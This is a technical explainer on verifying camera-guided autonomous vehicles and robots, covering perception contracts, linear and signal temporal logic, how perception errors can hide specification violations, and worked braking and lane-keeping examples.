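# Perception contracts and the verification of autonomous systems whose propositions come from learned perception

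## The closed loop and the propositions a network reads from images

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers routinely apply it to circuits and software. Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots are harder to verify because many of them rely on a neural network to turn camera images into a few facts about their surroundings, such as how far the car is from the centre of its lane or whether a pedestrian is at the crosswalk. The network sometimes gets these facts wrong, and the software that steers and brakes acts on them anyway. Over the past decade, researchers have developed several ways to reason about such systems. One uses perception contracts, which are conditions on the network's output under which the whole system stays safe.

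Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe a camera-guided system as a ring of four functions. The state x is the true condition of the system and its surroundings at one time step. For a car that keeps its lane, the state consists of the car's position and heading. A sensor function s turns the state into an image. The image also depends on things outside the state, so s takes a second input e, the environment: light, weather, road surface, the paint on the road. The perception network h turns the image into a percept, which is either a label or an estimate of part of the state. In the lane-keeping car, a network called LaneNet finds the lane-marking pixels in a 512 by 256 image, and a curve-fitting step reduces them to two numbers, the distance from the lane centre and the angle between car and lane. The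 controller g turns the percept into an action, here a steering angle. The dynamics f turn the current state and the action into the next state. Chained together, the four functions give the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

An execution is the sequence of states that this equation produces from one starting state under one value of e. Hsieh and colleagues hold e fixed during an execution, an assumption that a car driving into a tunnel would violate. A safety claim is that no execution from a given set of starting states, in any of a given range of environments, reaches an unsafe state.

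Because the system is a loop, an error at one step changes the action, and therefore the next state and the next image. A network's accuracy on a fixed set of test images is therefore not enough to establish whether the car stays on the road. The difficulty lies in s and h. Engineers write g themselves and have decent models of f, but nobody knows exactly how rain or low sun alters an image, and Hsieh and colleagues see no sense in proving anything mathematically about s. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) introduces an ideal observer h*, which gets the needed quantities directly from the true state. With h* in the loop, standard control theory can find an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside, but the guarantee no longer holds when the real h replaces h*. In one of the paper's simulated bad-weather scenes, the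 detector misses a nearby vehicle.

### A temporal specification for one crosswalk

Driving requirements concern whole sequences of states, and temporal logic is a family of languages for writing such requirements. The following example comes from *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021), with the paper's sidewalk changed to a crosswalk. A car drives along a road of numbered cells and must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk if and only if a pedestrian is at the crosswalk.

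Atomic propositions are basic statements that are true or false at each time step. This example uses four: *ped* (a pedestrian is at the crosswalk), *line* (the car is in the last cell before the crosswalk), *past* (the car is beyond that cell) and *stop* (the car's speed is zero). A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. If the car is stopped in the last cell while a pedestrian is at the crosswalk, the label is {*ped*, *line*, *stop*}. An execution produces a sequence of labels, called a trace.

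Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and operators that range over the trace:

- G p, "always p", holds if p is true at every step.
- F p, "eventually p", holds if p is true at some step. F *past* requires the car to get beyond the line sooner or later.
- p U q, "p until q", holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. (¬*past*) U (¬*ped*) keeps the car short of the crosswalk until nobody is on it. If the pedestrian never leaves, the formula is false however patiently the car waits, because q has to come true at some point.

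The "if and only if" becomes two rules:

G(*ped* ∨ ¬(*line* ∧ *stop*))

G((*ped* ∧ (*line* ∨ *past*)) → (*line* ∧ *stop*))

The first rule forbids stopping at the line when there is no pedestrian. The second says that if a pedestrian is present, a car that has reached the last cell must be stopped there. A car that stopped permanently three cells earlier would satisfy both rules, so Badithela and colleagues add a third that forbids stopping in the earlier cells. Their scene is static. If pedestrians could come and go, the second rule would be too strict, because a car would violate it whenever someone stepped onto the crosswalk after the car had passed.

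Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued signals over time intervals, so a basic statement can be "the distance to the obstacle is at least 5 metres". The robustness of an STL formula is a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it. The size of the number gives the margin.

### Two traces and three claims

Temporal logic can be used to build controllers as well as to check them. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents a method that takes a robot model and a formula and generates a controller guaranteed to satisfy the formula, or no controller if it cannot guarantee this. Engineers call such controllers correct by construction. The formulas have the form φe → φs, meaning that if the environment behaves as φe describes, the robot behaves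 as φs requires. The robot learns about the environment through true-or-false sensor propositions, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider a vision system a reasonable example of such a sensor. They assume that the sensors always report the state of the world correctly and leave relaxing that assumption to future research.

The formula ranges over sensor propositions, so strictly the method proves something about sensor readings and the robot's own actions. The result extends to actual pedestrians only under the assumption of perfect sensing. Sensor errors can also make the guarantee vacuous. Suppose φe includes the condition that a pedestrian, once at the crosswalk, stays until the car has stopped. If the detector loses the person for one frame before the car stops, its readings violate φe, and the implication then holds trivially, whatever the robot does.

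Once a network computes the propositions, then, every execution has two traces. The true trace lists the propositions that really held, and the perceived trace lists the ones the network reported. Three claims are easy to run together:

1. The true trace satisfies the formula.
2. The perceived trace satisfies the formula.
3. The two traces agree at every step.

People on the crosswalk care about the first. A correct-by-construction controller delivers the second. Claims 2 and 3 together imply claim 1, but claim 2 alone does not. Take a car that knows its own position exactly and a network that mistakes the pedestrian for some other object in every frame:

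| Step | Car | True propositions | Perceived propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two cells before the line cell, moving | *ped* | none |
| 1 | one cell before the line cell, moving | *ped* | none |
| 2 | in the line cell, moving | *ped*, *line* | *line* |
| 3 | beyond the line cell, moving | *ped*, *past* | *past* |

Both rules hold on the perceived trace, since no pedestrian appears in it and the car never stops, but the second rule fails at step 2 of the true trace. The controller has behaved as it was proved to, and an engineer who replayed the log of network outputs would find no fault. If the network instead mistakes a mailbox for a person, the car stops when nobody is there. Both rules again hold on the perceived trace, but the first fails on the true one.

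Claim 3 is stronger than safety requires, though. If the network misses the pedestrian only at step 0 and the car still has room to brake, the traces differ but no harm results. A method can therefore allow some errors and show that claim 1 still holds, or that it holds with a known probability. *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) is an early example of the probabilistic approach. It takes controllers that are guaranteed correct under perfect sensing and calculates the probability that the formulas still hold when sensing is imperfect. Badithela and colleagues calculated this kind of probability for their pedestrian scene from a table of a classifier's error rates.

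The gap between the traces also affects runtime monitors, which evaluate a formula while the system operates. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls a monitor semantically correct only if its verdicts match an evaluation of the true execution. It notes that a proposition such as "the gripper is holding the object" requires an extra classifier or a handcrafted detector, which can itself be brittle or poorly calibrated. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the task can be described by a reward machine, a small automaton that issues reward according to the propositions seen so far. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), most methods for learning these machines from experience assume a perfect labelling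 function, so errors in the labels lead to an incorrect machine.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues stated their assumption, but Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) suggest in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that authors often leave the link between perception and safety implicit. They reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems run by software, and identified 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 percent of the tags. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5 percent of the assumption tags, compared with 53.8 percent for assumptions about models. Perception also made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Some of this may be because perception plays little part in some of the systems, and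 Li and colleagues note that broader modelling assumptions sometimes cover perception.

### Why nobody writes "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels

Verifying the network by itself would mean proving that h reports a pedestrian for exactly the images that contain one, and nobody has a formula that defines those images. Existing tools can prove properties of neural networks, but they need the property as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. Here the inputs are pixels, and a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. The formula would have to separate the lists that show a person from the rest.

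Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked early on what the specification is for a module that tells humans from other objects. Defining a pedestrian as a suitable arrangement of legs, arms, torso and head doesn't settle this, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to specify in pixels as "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. *CAMUS* (2019) points out a circularity. To state that the network found every pedestrian in an image, one must already know where the pedestrians are, and a flawless method for extracting that from the image would have solved the original problem. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that it is impossible to write a formal specification of correct pedestrian classification that network verifiers could analyse. "Impossible" may be stronger than the argument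 supports, but no one seems to have a counterexample. The verifiers can prove local robustness, meaning that slightly altered copies of a given image all receive the same label. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the label is correct.

The requirement on the whole system is easier to specify because it concerns the state, where positions and distances are ordinary numbers. "Keep a minimum distance from every object", for example, mentions no image and no network. Seshia and colleagues concluded that engineers should specify the system end to end and perhaps not attempt an exact specification of the learned part at all. A usable condition on perception can likewise relate the percept to the state without mentioning the image. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025), that no one can realistically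 define lane markings by pixel colour. But an engineer can require the estimated distance from the lane centre to be within some bound r of the true distance. A network verifier cannot check this condition because the true distance is not among the network's inputs, but a simulator or an instrumented test track supplies both numbers.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Such a condition splits the problem into two parts. The first is to prove that the controller and the dynamics keep the system safe whenever the percepts meet the condition, and the second is to check that the real network's percepts do meet it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and the formula φe → φs of Kress-Gazit and colleagues already has that form, with the assumption placed on the environment. The first part involves only f, g and the condition, so decades of tools from control theory and program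 analysis apply. The second part involves s and h, and for it Hsieh and colleagues offer statistical evidence from sampled states and environments rather than a formal proof.

The result is a proof whose hypothesis has been tested. Li and colleagues state the general principle that a guarantee about a model carries over to the deployed system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true, such as the assumption that images in operation follow the same distribution as the data used in design. If the condition is a tight error bound, the safety proof is easy but the network is likely to fail the check. A loose bound has the opposite effect, and for a given controller there may be no bound that allows both the proof and the check to succeed.

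Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) were the first to take a learned classifier out of the loop in this way, and they were looking for failures rather than proofs. Their paper, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studies an emergency braking system in which radar covers the last 30 metres and an image classifier must spot obstacles farther away. They simulated the system twice, once with a dummy classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Starting speeds and distances that are safe with the first dummy and unsafe with the second form a "region of uncertainty", where the real classifier's mistakes can matter. They searched only this region for pictures that fool the real network, then fed those pictures back into the full simulation to see whether the car crashed.

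Some misclassifications caused crashes. At 25 mph and 40 metres from a stationary car, misclassifying a dim image with the car in the middle of the road led to a collision (robustness −24.60). At 28 mph and 50 metres, a misclassification was harmless (robustness 9.93). A second network, Inception-v3, misread a car less than 5 metres away, but this didn't affect safety because the system relied on radar at that range. A plain error rate would count these errors equally, even though their effect on safety depended on the state in which they occurred.

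Falsification can find failures but cannot show that a system has none. The two dummy classifiers also do not cover everything a real classifier can do. A classifier that is right in one frame and wrong in the next might cause a crash that neither dummy causes. Dreossi and colleagues did not expect to prove correctness for models as complex as theirs, though they saw a way to do so if a verifier could cover the whole region of uncertainty. Mitra and colleagues describe later work in which Ghosh and others abstracted perception as a relation that allows a range of outputs for each true state, and used this abstraction to obtain formal guarantees about the controller.

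## How a wrong proposition changes the truth of a temporal formula

The perceived trace of a car's finished trip can differ from the true trace through false positives (the network marked a false proposition as true) and false negatives (it marked a true one as false). The trajectory is fixed, so these errors can no longer change what the car did. They can change only the verdict on whether the trip satisfied the formula, and logic alone determines how.

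### Which errors can hide a violation

The direction of an error matters. To see which direction is dangerous, rewrite the formula until every negation stands directly in front of a proposition. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the rewriting rules, which for the operators used here come to the following:

- ¬¬φ becomes φ.
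- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, and ¬(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ.
- ¬G φ becomes F ¬φ, and ¬F φ becomes G ¬φ.
- ¬(φ U ψ) becomes (¬φ) R (¬ψ). The operator R, "release", here requires ψ to stay false up to and including the first step at which φ fails, or forever if φ never fails.

When negation applies only to propositions, all the remaining operators are monotone. If a trace satisfies the formula and one of its building blocks, p or ¬p, switches from false to true at some step, the trace still satisfies the formula. So if p occurs only without a negation, only false positives on p can make a violated formula look satisfied, and false negatives can at most raise a false alarm. If p occurs only with a negation, only false negatives can hide a violation. If p occurs both with and without a negation, either kind of error can hide a violation.

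The two crosswalk rules become:

G(*ped* ∨ ¬*line* ∨ ¬*stop*)

G(¬*ped* ∨ (¬*line* ∧ ¬*past*) ∨ (*line* ∧ *stop*))

*ped* is negated in the second rule but not in the first, so a phantom pedestrian can hide a needless stop, and a missed pedestrian can hide a failure to stop. An engineer who cared only about the second rule could tune the detector to report a pedestrian in uncertain cases. If the detector then never missed a pedestrian, and the other propositions were correct, the true trace would satisfy the rule whenever the perceived trace did, even if the two traces disagreed in thousands of frames. This no longer works when both rules apply, because phantom pedestrians can hide violations of the first.

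The temporal operators also differ in how many errors it takes to hide a failure:

| Formula | How it fails | Errors that hide the failure |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is false at k steps | a false positive on p at each of the k steps |
| F p | p is never true | one false positive on p, at any step |
| p U q | q is never true | one false positive on q, if p holds at every earlier step |
| p U q | p fails before q first holds | one false positive on q no later than the first failure of p, or a false positive on p at every failure before q |

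False alarms, in which a satisfied formula looks violated, follow the opposite pattern. A single false negative causes one for G p, but one occurs for F p only if the network misses p at every step where p holds.

A single perception error can permanently satisfy an "until" formula. For example, (¬*past*) U (¬*ped*) expresses the rule to wait until the crosswalk is clear. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame, the perceived trace satisfies the formula immediately, and the formula stays satisfied even if the pedestrian reappears in the next frame. A rule under G applies at every step, so one bad frame cannot discharge it for the rest of the run.

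### Sets of labels and a third truth value

A perception system can also output a set of possible labels at each step instead of a single label, on the assumption that the set contains the true label. Conformal prediction is one way to build sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey it in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

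A proposition counts as true at a step if it belongs to every label in the set, false if it belongs to none, and unknown otherwise. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) sets out Kleene's strong three-valued logic, which extends the usual connectives to the third value. With the values ordered false < unknown < true, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. G takes the smallest value across the steps, and F takes the largest. G p is therefore false if p is false at even one step, however many other steps are unknown, but it is unknown if p is true at 599 steps and unknown at one.

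If this evaluation returns "true", the formula holds on every trace formed by picking one label from each set. The true trace is one of these, so the car satisfied the formula, and the network did not have to single out the correct label. Likewise, if the evaluation returns "false", the formula fails on every such trace, so the car violated it. Both conclusions assume that every set contains the true label. If a set omits it, a verdict of "true" can be wrong, because the third value represents missing information but does not account for errors.

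Three-valued evaluation can return unknown for a formula that holds on every possible trace. The simplest example is the tautology *ped* ∨ ¬*ped*. When *ped* is unknown, so is ¬*ped*, and the disjunction takes the larger of the two values, which is also unknown. The same happens in practice when a detector cannot decide between a pedestrian and a cyclist. The label set is {{*ped*}, {*cyclist*}}, and "there is a pedestrian or a cyclist" holds for both labels, but three-valued evaluation treats each proposition separately and returns unknown. One can avoid this by translating the formula into an automaton and tracking every state the automaton could have reached under some choice of labels. This gives the exact answer as long as any label in one step's set can be followed by any label in the next step's set.

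Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, use another property of Kleene's logic. If a known input becomes unknown, the verdict may become unknown too, but it cannot flip between true and false. In an ordinary recurrent network trained to judge STL formulas, a lost sensor input can silently reverse the verdict. Damera and colleagues train a recurrent monitor that becomes a circuit of three-valued logic gates. Of the 19,683 possible two-input gates, 197 have the no-flip property, including "and" and "or". The training procedure substitutes these gates only where doing so barely reduces accuracy, so a finished circuit may still contain gates without this property.

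### Margins in signal temporal logic

When propositions come from thresholds on measured quantities, they have numerical values as well as the truth values true, false and unknown. In STL, a predicate has the form h(x) ≥ 0, and its value at time t is h(x(t)). The robustness ρ of a whole formula is computed from these values by the same rules as in Kleene's logic: negation changes the sign, "and" and G take the minimum, and "or" and F take the maximum. For p U q, each candidate step for q is assigned the minimum of q's value at that step and p's values at all earlier steps, and ρ is the maximum of these minima.

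Now suppose perception gets every predicate's value wrong by at most ε at every step. Then the robustness computed from the perceived values is also off by at most ε. The proof goes by induction over the structure of the formula:

1. For a single predicate, the claim is the assumption itself.
2. A negation changes the sign of both the true and the perceived value, so their difference keeps its size.
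3. For a minimum, let b₁, …, bₙ be the true values and a₁, …, aₙ the perceived ones, with each aᵢ within ε of bᵢ. If bₖ is the smallest true value, then min a ≤ aₖ ≤ bₖ + ε = min b + ε. Exchanging a and b gives the inequality in the other direction. A maximum works the same way with the signs reversed.

The temporal operators only take minima and maxima over time steps, so they need no separate proof. If the perceived robustness is above ε, the true trajectory satisfies the formula, and if it is below −ε, the true trajectory violates the formula. The bound is the same for 600 steps as for six million, because a minimum selects one value rather than adding up the errors across steps.

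Fainekos and Pappas proved the result in geometric form for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. They assign each proposition the signed distance from the current signal value to the edge of the region where the proposition holds. If a formula's robustness is ε > 0, every signal that stays closer than ε to the original at all times also satisfies the formula. In one of their examples, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals meet this requirement, one comfortably and one barely, and a small amount of bounded noise is enough to make the second fail.

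The method cannot decide a proposition when the estimate is too close to the threshold. Suppose the proposition is "the distance is under 5 m" and the distance estimate is accurate to within 0.3 m. If the estimate is 5.2 m, the true distance could be anywhere from 4.9 to 5.5 m, so the proposition may be true or false. The method can decide it only when the estimate is more than 0.3 m from 5 m, and no change to the logic can remove this limit. A designer who needs a true gap of at least 5 m can require an estimated gap of at least 5.3 m, but this rejects some trajectories that meet the requirement.

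The ε in the theorem bounds the error in h, which can be much larger than the error in the state. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states the result for predicate functions that are Lipschitz, meaning that h changes by at most a fixed factor times the change in the state. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) extends this kind of bound to random signals, path by path. The factor can be large. For example, the predicate "the gap exceeds the braking distance" has h = d − v²/(2a). With a deceleration of 8 m/s², the braking distance is 25 m at 20 m/s and 27.6 m at 21 m/s, so an error of 1 m/s in the speed estimate changes h by 2.6 m, even if the distance estimate is exact.

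Robustness values can also be too pessimistic, for the same reason that Kleene's logic can return unknown for a tautology. Fainekos and Pappas give the example "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)", which no signal can violate. For the constant signal x = 0, both inequalities have robustness 0, so the formula does too, as if the slightest disturbance could make it false. They prove that the computed robustness is exact for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always", with negations only on propositions.

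A single ε for all steps is crude, since camera-based estimates are usually far more accurate for a car at 10 metres than for one at 80. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, let each predicate have its own interval of possible values at each step. The minimum of two intervals runs from the smaller of the lower ends to the smaller of the upper ends, and the whole formula also gets an interval. The verdict is true if the formula's interval lies entirely at or above zero, false if it lies entirely below zero, and undefined otherwise. Baird and colleagues prove that the true robustness always lies in this interval.

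Interval arithmetic does not account for how errors are related. If x lies somewhere in [−10, 10], it puts x − x in [−20, 20], although the answer is always 0. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that sensor errors are usually related. They split a sensor's error into an unknown constant offset and a noise term that changes with each reading. In their example, a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, and readings can be off by up to 1, with at most 0.5 from the offset and 0.5 from noise. Suppose two of the readings are 1.4 and 5.6. Each reading alone is compatible with a safe value, but the first value is safe only if the offset is −0.1 or lower, and the second only if it is +0.1 or higher. No constant offset meets both conditions, so the quantity left its range at least once, though we cannot tell when.

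The same group later built this idea into a monitoring language. In *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) describe a warehouse robot whose distance readings can be off by 0.9 because of poor calibration and by a further 0.1 at each measurement. A monitor that checked each step separately accepted the run, but an analysis of the complete log proved a violation. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) treats time stamps similarly, as subject to a constant unknown delay plus jitter, which suits observations that are correct but late. It is less clear how far this helps with a neural network. A camera mounted at a slight angle produces something like a constant offset, but a network's errors also change with the scene, and no data sheet specifies how they change.

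### Probability thresholds on an uncertain map

Robots often build a map as they move and keep a probability distribution over each object's location and type. Researchers call this an uncertain semantic map. A proposition such as "the robot is within 1 m of a triangle" then has a probability, and the designer has to decide how high that probability must be to treat the proposition as true.

In *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*, Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015) choose a confidence level, say 95 percent, and take a region of possible maps that contains the true map with that probability. If all maps in the region give the robot's current position the same label, the planner keeps the label. If the labels differ, the planner discards them, and the step makes no progress on the task. This is the set-valued approach with the set derived from a map. The proof works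 for tasks of reaching places, possibly in a certain order, because extra labels in the true trace cannot undo such a task. Safety requires the opposite rule, so the planner counts a position as unsafe if any map in the region makes it unsafe.

A plan that passes this test satisfies the task in the real environment with at least the chosen probability. Fu and colleagues write "equal to", but the probability can be higher because the plan may also satisfy the task on maps outside the region. The region has to cover the whole map at once. If 20 landmarks have independent errors and each gets its own 95 percent region, all 20 are inside their regions only about 36 percent of the time. In a simulation, the robot had to visit a triangle as part of a longer task. At 95 percent confidence, it went to a distant triangle whose position was well known. At 50 percent, it traveled less by choosing a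 nearer one whose position was less certain.

Fu and colleagues plan on a map that never changes, and assume that the robot knows each landmark's class. *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, 2020) drops both assumptions and puts the threshold inside the proposition: "the probability of being within r of a person is at least 1 − δ". Its robots can gather more observations before they act. Under the paper's assumptions (measurements that depend linearly on landmark positions, with Gaussian noise of known size), a standard estimator called the Kalman filter gives in advance the uncertainty that will remain after a measurement. The planner can therefore choose a route that passes close enough to a landmark to locate it precisely, and can find a plan where the initial map allowed none. The planner cannot predict how the class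 probabilities will change, because that depends on images the robot has not yet seen. The robots update these probabilities as they travel and replan when the map has changed significantly.

Negating a proposition that has a probability threshold can make a formula accept dangerous routes. In one example, a drone must avoid poles until it reaches a person, and "avoid" is the negation of "the probability of being near a pole is at least 1 − δ". With δ = 0.05, the negated proposition is true whenever that probability is below 95 percent, so a route with a 90 percent chance of hitting a pole would pass. The designer can choose a separate δ for each proposition, and δ has to be close to 1 for things the drone must avoid. Kantaros and colleagues deliberately placed the thresholds on single propositions so that a user can demand more certainty about some parts of a mission than others. But the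 formula then describes the robot's beliefs at each step, so satisfying it does not directly give a probability that the whole mission succeeds.

### One error in a thousand frames

A small per-frame error rate can add up to a large chance of error over many frames. Suppose a detector mislabels one frame in a thousand, and a manoeuvre takes 600 frames, or 20 seconds at 30 frames per second. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of an error-free run is 0.999^600, or about 55 percent.

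Without independence, we can use only the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their probabilities. The sum here is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6, so the bound guarantees only that at least 40 percent of runs are error-free. To guarantee 99 percent, the error rate has to be at most 0.01/600, or about 0.0017 percent per frame. Assuming independence would barely raise this limit. Even if the test frames are independent, an engineer needs to test about 180,000 of them without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is this low.

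Errors in video are rarely independent, since successive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same light. This correlation usually increases the share of runs with no errors. At one extreme, the errors all fall in the same runs, so one run in a thousand is wrong throughout and the other 99.9 percent are flawless. At the other, no run contains more than one error, and 60 percent of the runs are spoiled. The union bound has to hold even in this second, unlikely case. The 95 percent figure from Fu and colleagues does not shrink with the length of the trip because their errors are fully correlated, with the true map either inside the region for the whole trip or outside it for the whole trip.

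Correlated errors increase the risk when safety depends on at least one detection being correct. Imagine a car that brakes if it detects a pedestrian in at least one of ten frames, with a detector that misses 5 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. If every miss is caused by a dark coat that defeats the detector in all ten frames, the chance is 5 percent. Whether correlation raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how many errors are needed to hide a failure. A single false positive can hide the failure of F p, and clustering makes a given run less likely to contain one. Hiding a long violation of G p requires an error at every step of the violation, which clustering makes more likely.

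The margin bound for STL avoids this accumulation only if the bound ε holds at every step. If it holds with 99.9 percent probability per frame, the arithmetic above applies again. One way to avoid the sum is to bound the error in the robustness of a whole trajectory directly, as in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023). Many errors are harmless, but counting only the harmful ones requires a model of how the system moves between states, such as a Markov chain.

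### When the label steers the car

In operation, the trajectory depends on the labels, because each label affects the car's action and so the next image. A falsely detected pedestrian therefore causes a moving car to stop needlessly, whereas the same error in a finished log can make a needless stop look justified when the formula is checked.

The union bound on the probability of an error-free run also applies in the closed loop if the per-frame error rates are those for the states the car would visit with perfect labels. Under otherwise identical conditions, an imaginary car with perfect labels passes through the same states as the real car until the network's first error. The real run is therefore error-free exactly when the network would have made no errors along the imaginary car's route.

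After the first error, the two cars follow different paths, and those error rates no longer apply. Test images recorded by a well-driven car will include few taken from the middle of a crosswalk with a pedestrian directly ahead, so they are little help in estimating how the network performs there. Whether the mistake ends in harm depends on where the wrong action takes the car, how much room is left to recover, and what the network outputs from the new position. The formula doesn't contain this information, so the analysis must include the controller and the dynamics.

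## What a perception contract is and what it proves

A perception contract lists, for each true state, the percepts that the rest of the system can tolerate there. Formally it is a map M from states to sets of percepts, together with an invariant R (a set of safe states) and a range E of environments. Miao and colleagues define it by two conditions. In the notation of the closed loop, they are:

- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every e in E, the real percept h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
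- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) lies in R.

The assume-guarantee argument requires both conformance, meaning that the network's percepts in state x fall within the set M(x), and correctness, meaning that the system meets its specification for every percept in M(x). Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. If M(x) contains every possible percept, any network conforms, and if M(x) is empty, correctness holds because there are no percepts to check.

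Together, the two conditions keep a system that starts in R inside R forever. The proof is an induction over time steps:

1. The starting state x(0) lies in R by assumption.
2. Suppose x(t) lies in R. By conformance, the percept z(t) lies in M(x(t)).
3. By correctness, x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(z(t))) then lies in R as well.

The result covers every execution from R, of any length, and involves no probabilities. Conformance covers every e in E, so the induction still works if the environment e changes from one frame to the next. For example, the result still holds when a car drives into a tunnel, as long as E includes the light inside.

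The proof requires f to describe the real vehicle. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) makes this an explicit hypothesis: every move the real environment can make must also be possible in the model. The model may allow more than one next state, so an engineer can account for skids of up to some angle without modelling how wet the road is.

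Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a variant that requires conformance on a set containing every state the real system can reach. They say this set can be a very crude overestimate, from which the contract then proves something much stronger. This is their reply to the objection that the requirement is circular, since the contract is supposed to tell us where the system can go. One can also check the set afterwards, because if the system never leaves it when M replaces the real perception, the same induction shows that the real system never leaves it either.

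### How much error a simple controller tolerates

Take a point at position x on a line. The network reports z = x + w, where w is its error, and the controller moves the point back by half the reported distance:

x' = x − 0.5z = 0.5(x − w)

Suppose the requirement is |x| ≤ 1. The next position meets it exactly when |x − w| ≤ 2, which holds for every error w with |w| ≤ 2 − |x|. The point can tolerate an error of 2 at the centre and 1 at the edge. A single bound for all positions has to be 1, the limit at the edge, and would reject a network that is off by 1.5 near the centre, even though that error is safe there.

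The largest correct contract is M(x) = [2x − 2, 2x + 2], which is centred on 2x rather than the true value x. At x = 1 the network may overestimate by up to 3 but underestimate by at most 1, because a large overestimate moves the point to the other side, which is allowed, while a larger underestimate moves it past the edge. Hsieh and colleagues use this freedom to centre M away from the true value when they centre it on the network's typical output, which may be biased.

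A stricter requirement leaves less room for perception error. If |x| may never grow, a symmetric bound has to be |w| ≤ |x|, so the network must make no error at the centre. Hsieh and colleagues met this problem with their lane-keeping car when they required that a combined error in position and heading never increase. The permitted radius of perception error shrank towards zero where the car was centred and straight, which is where it was safest. Astorga and colleagues relax such a requirement so that it applies only beyond some distance from the centre. In the example, one could require that |x| not grow while it exceeds 0.2, and that the point stay within 0.2 of the centre once it is there. The table gives the largest symmetric error bound for each requirement.

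| Position x | Stay within 1 | Never grow | Never grow beyond 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the relaxed requirement, a network that is always accurate to within 0.2 conforms.

These requirements don't guarantee that the point returns to the centre. A network that outputs 0 for every image has w = −x, which satisfies all three bounds, but the point stays where it is.

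### A contract on the label "pedestrian"

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 10 m/s with a camera that delivers 10 frames a second. The car brakes at 5 m/s² in each frame labelled "pedestrian" and otherwise holds its speed. It must stop before the crosswalk if somebody is there.

The braking distance is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m, and the car covers 1 m between frames. If the network misses the pedestrian at 11 m or more, the next frame arrives with at least 10 m left, and the car can still stop. If it misses at 10.5 m, the next frame arrives at 9.5 m, which is too late. At this speed, the label has to be right at distances under 11 m and may be wrong farther out.

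For a general speed v and distance d, the contract is:

- M(x) = {"pedestrian"} if a pedestrian is present and d < v²/10 + v/10.
- M(x) = {"pedestrian", "none"} in every other state.

The invariant R consists of all states without a pedestrian and all states with d ≥ v²/10, where the car can still stop. Braking leaves the margin d − v²/10 unchanged, and holding the speed for one frame reduces it by v/10, so correctness follows. At 5 m/s, the label only has to be right when the pedestrian is within 3 m. If the car started to brake early, a few later misses are also safe, because the state includes both d and v.

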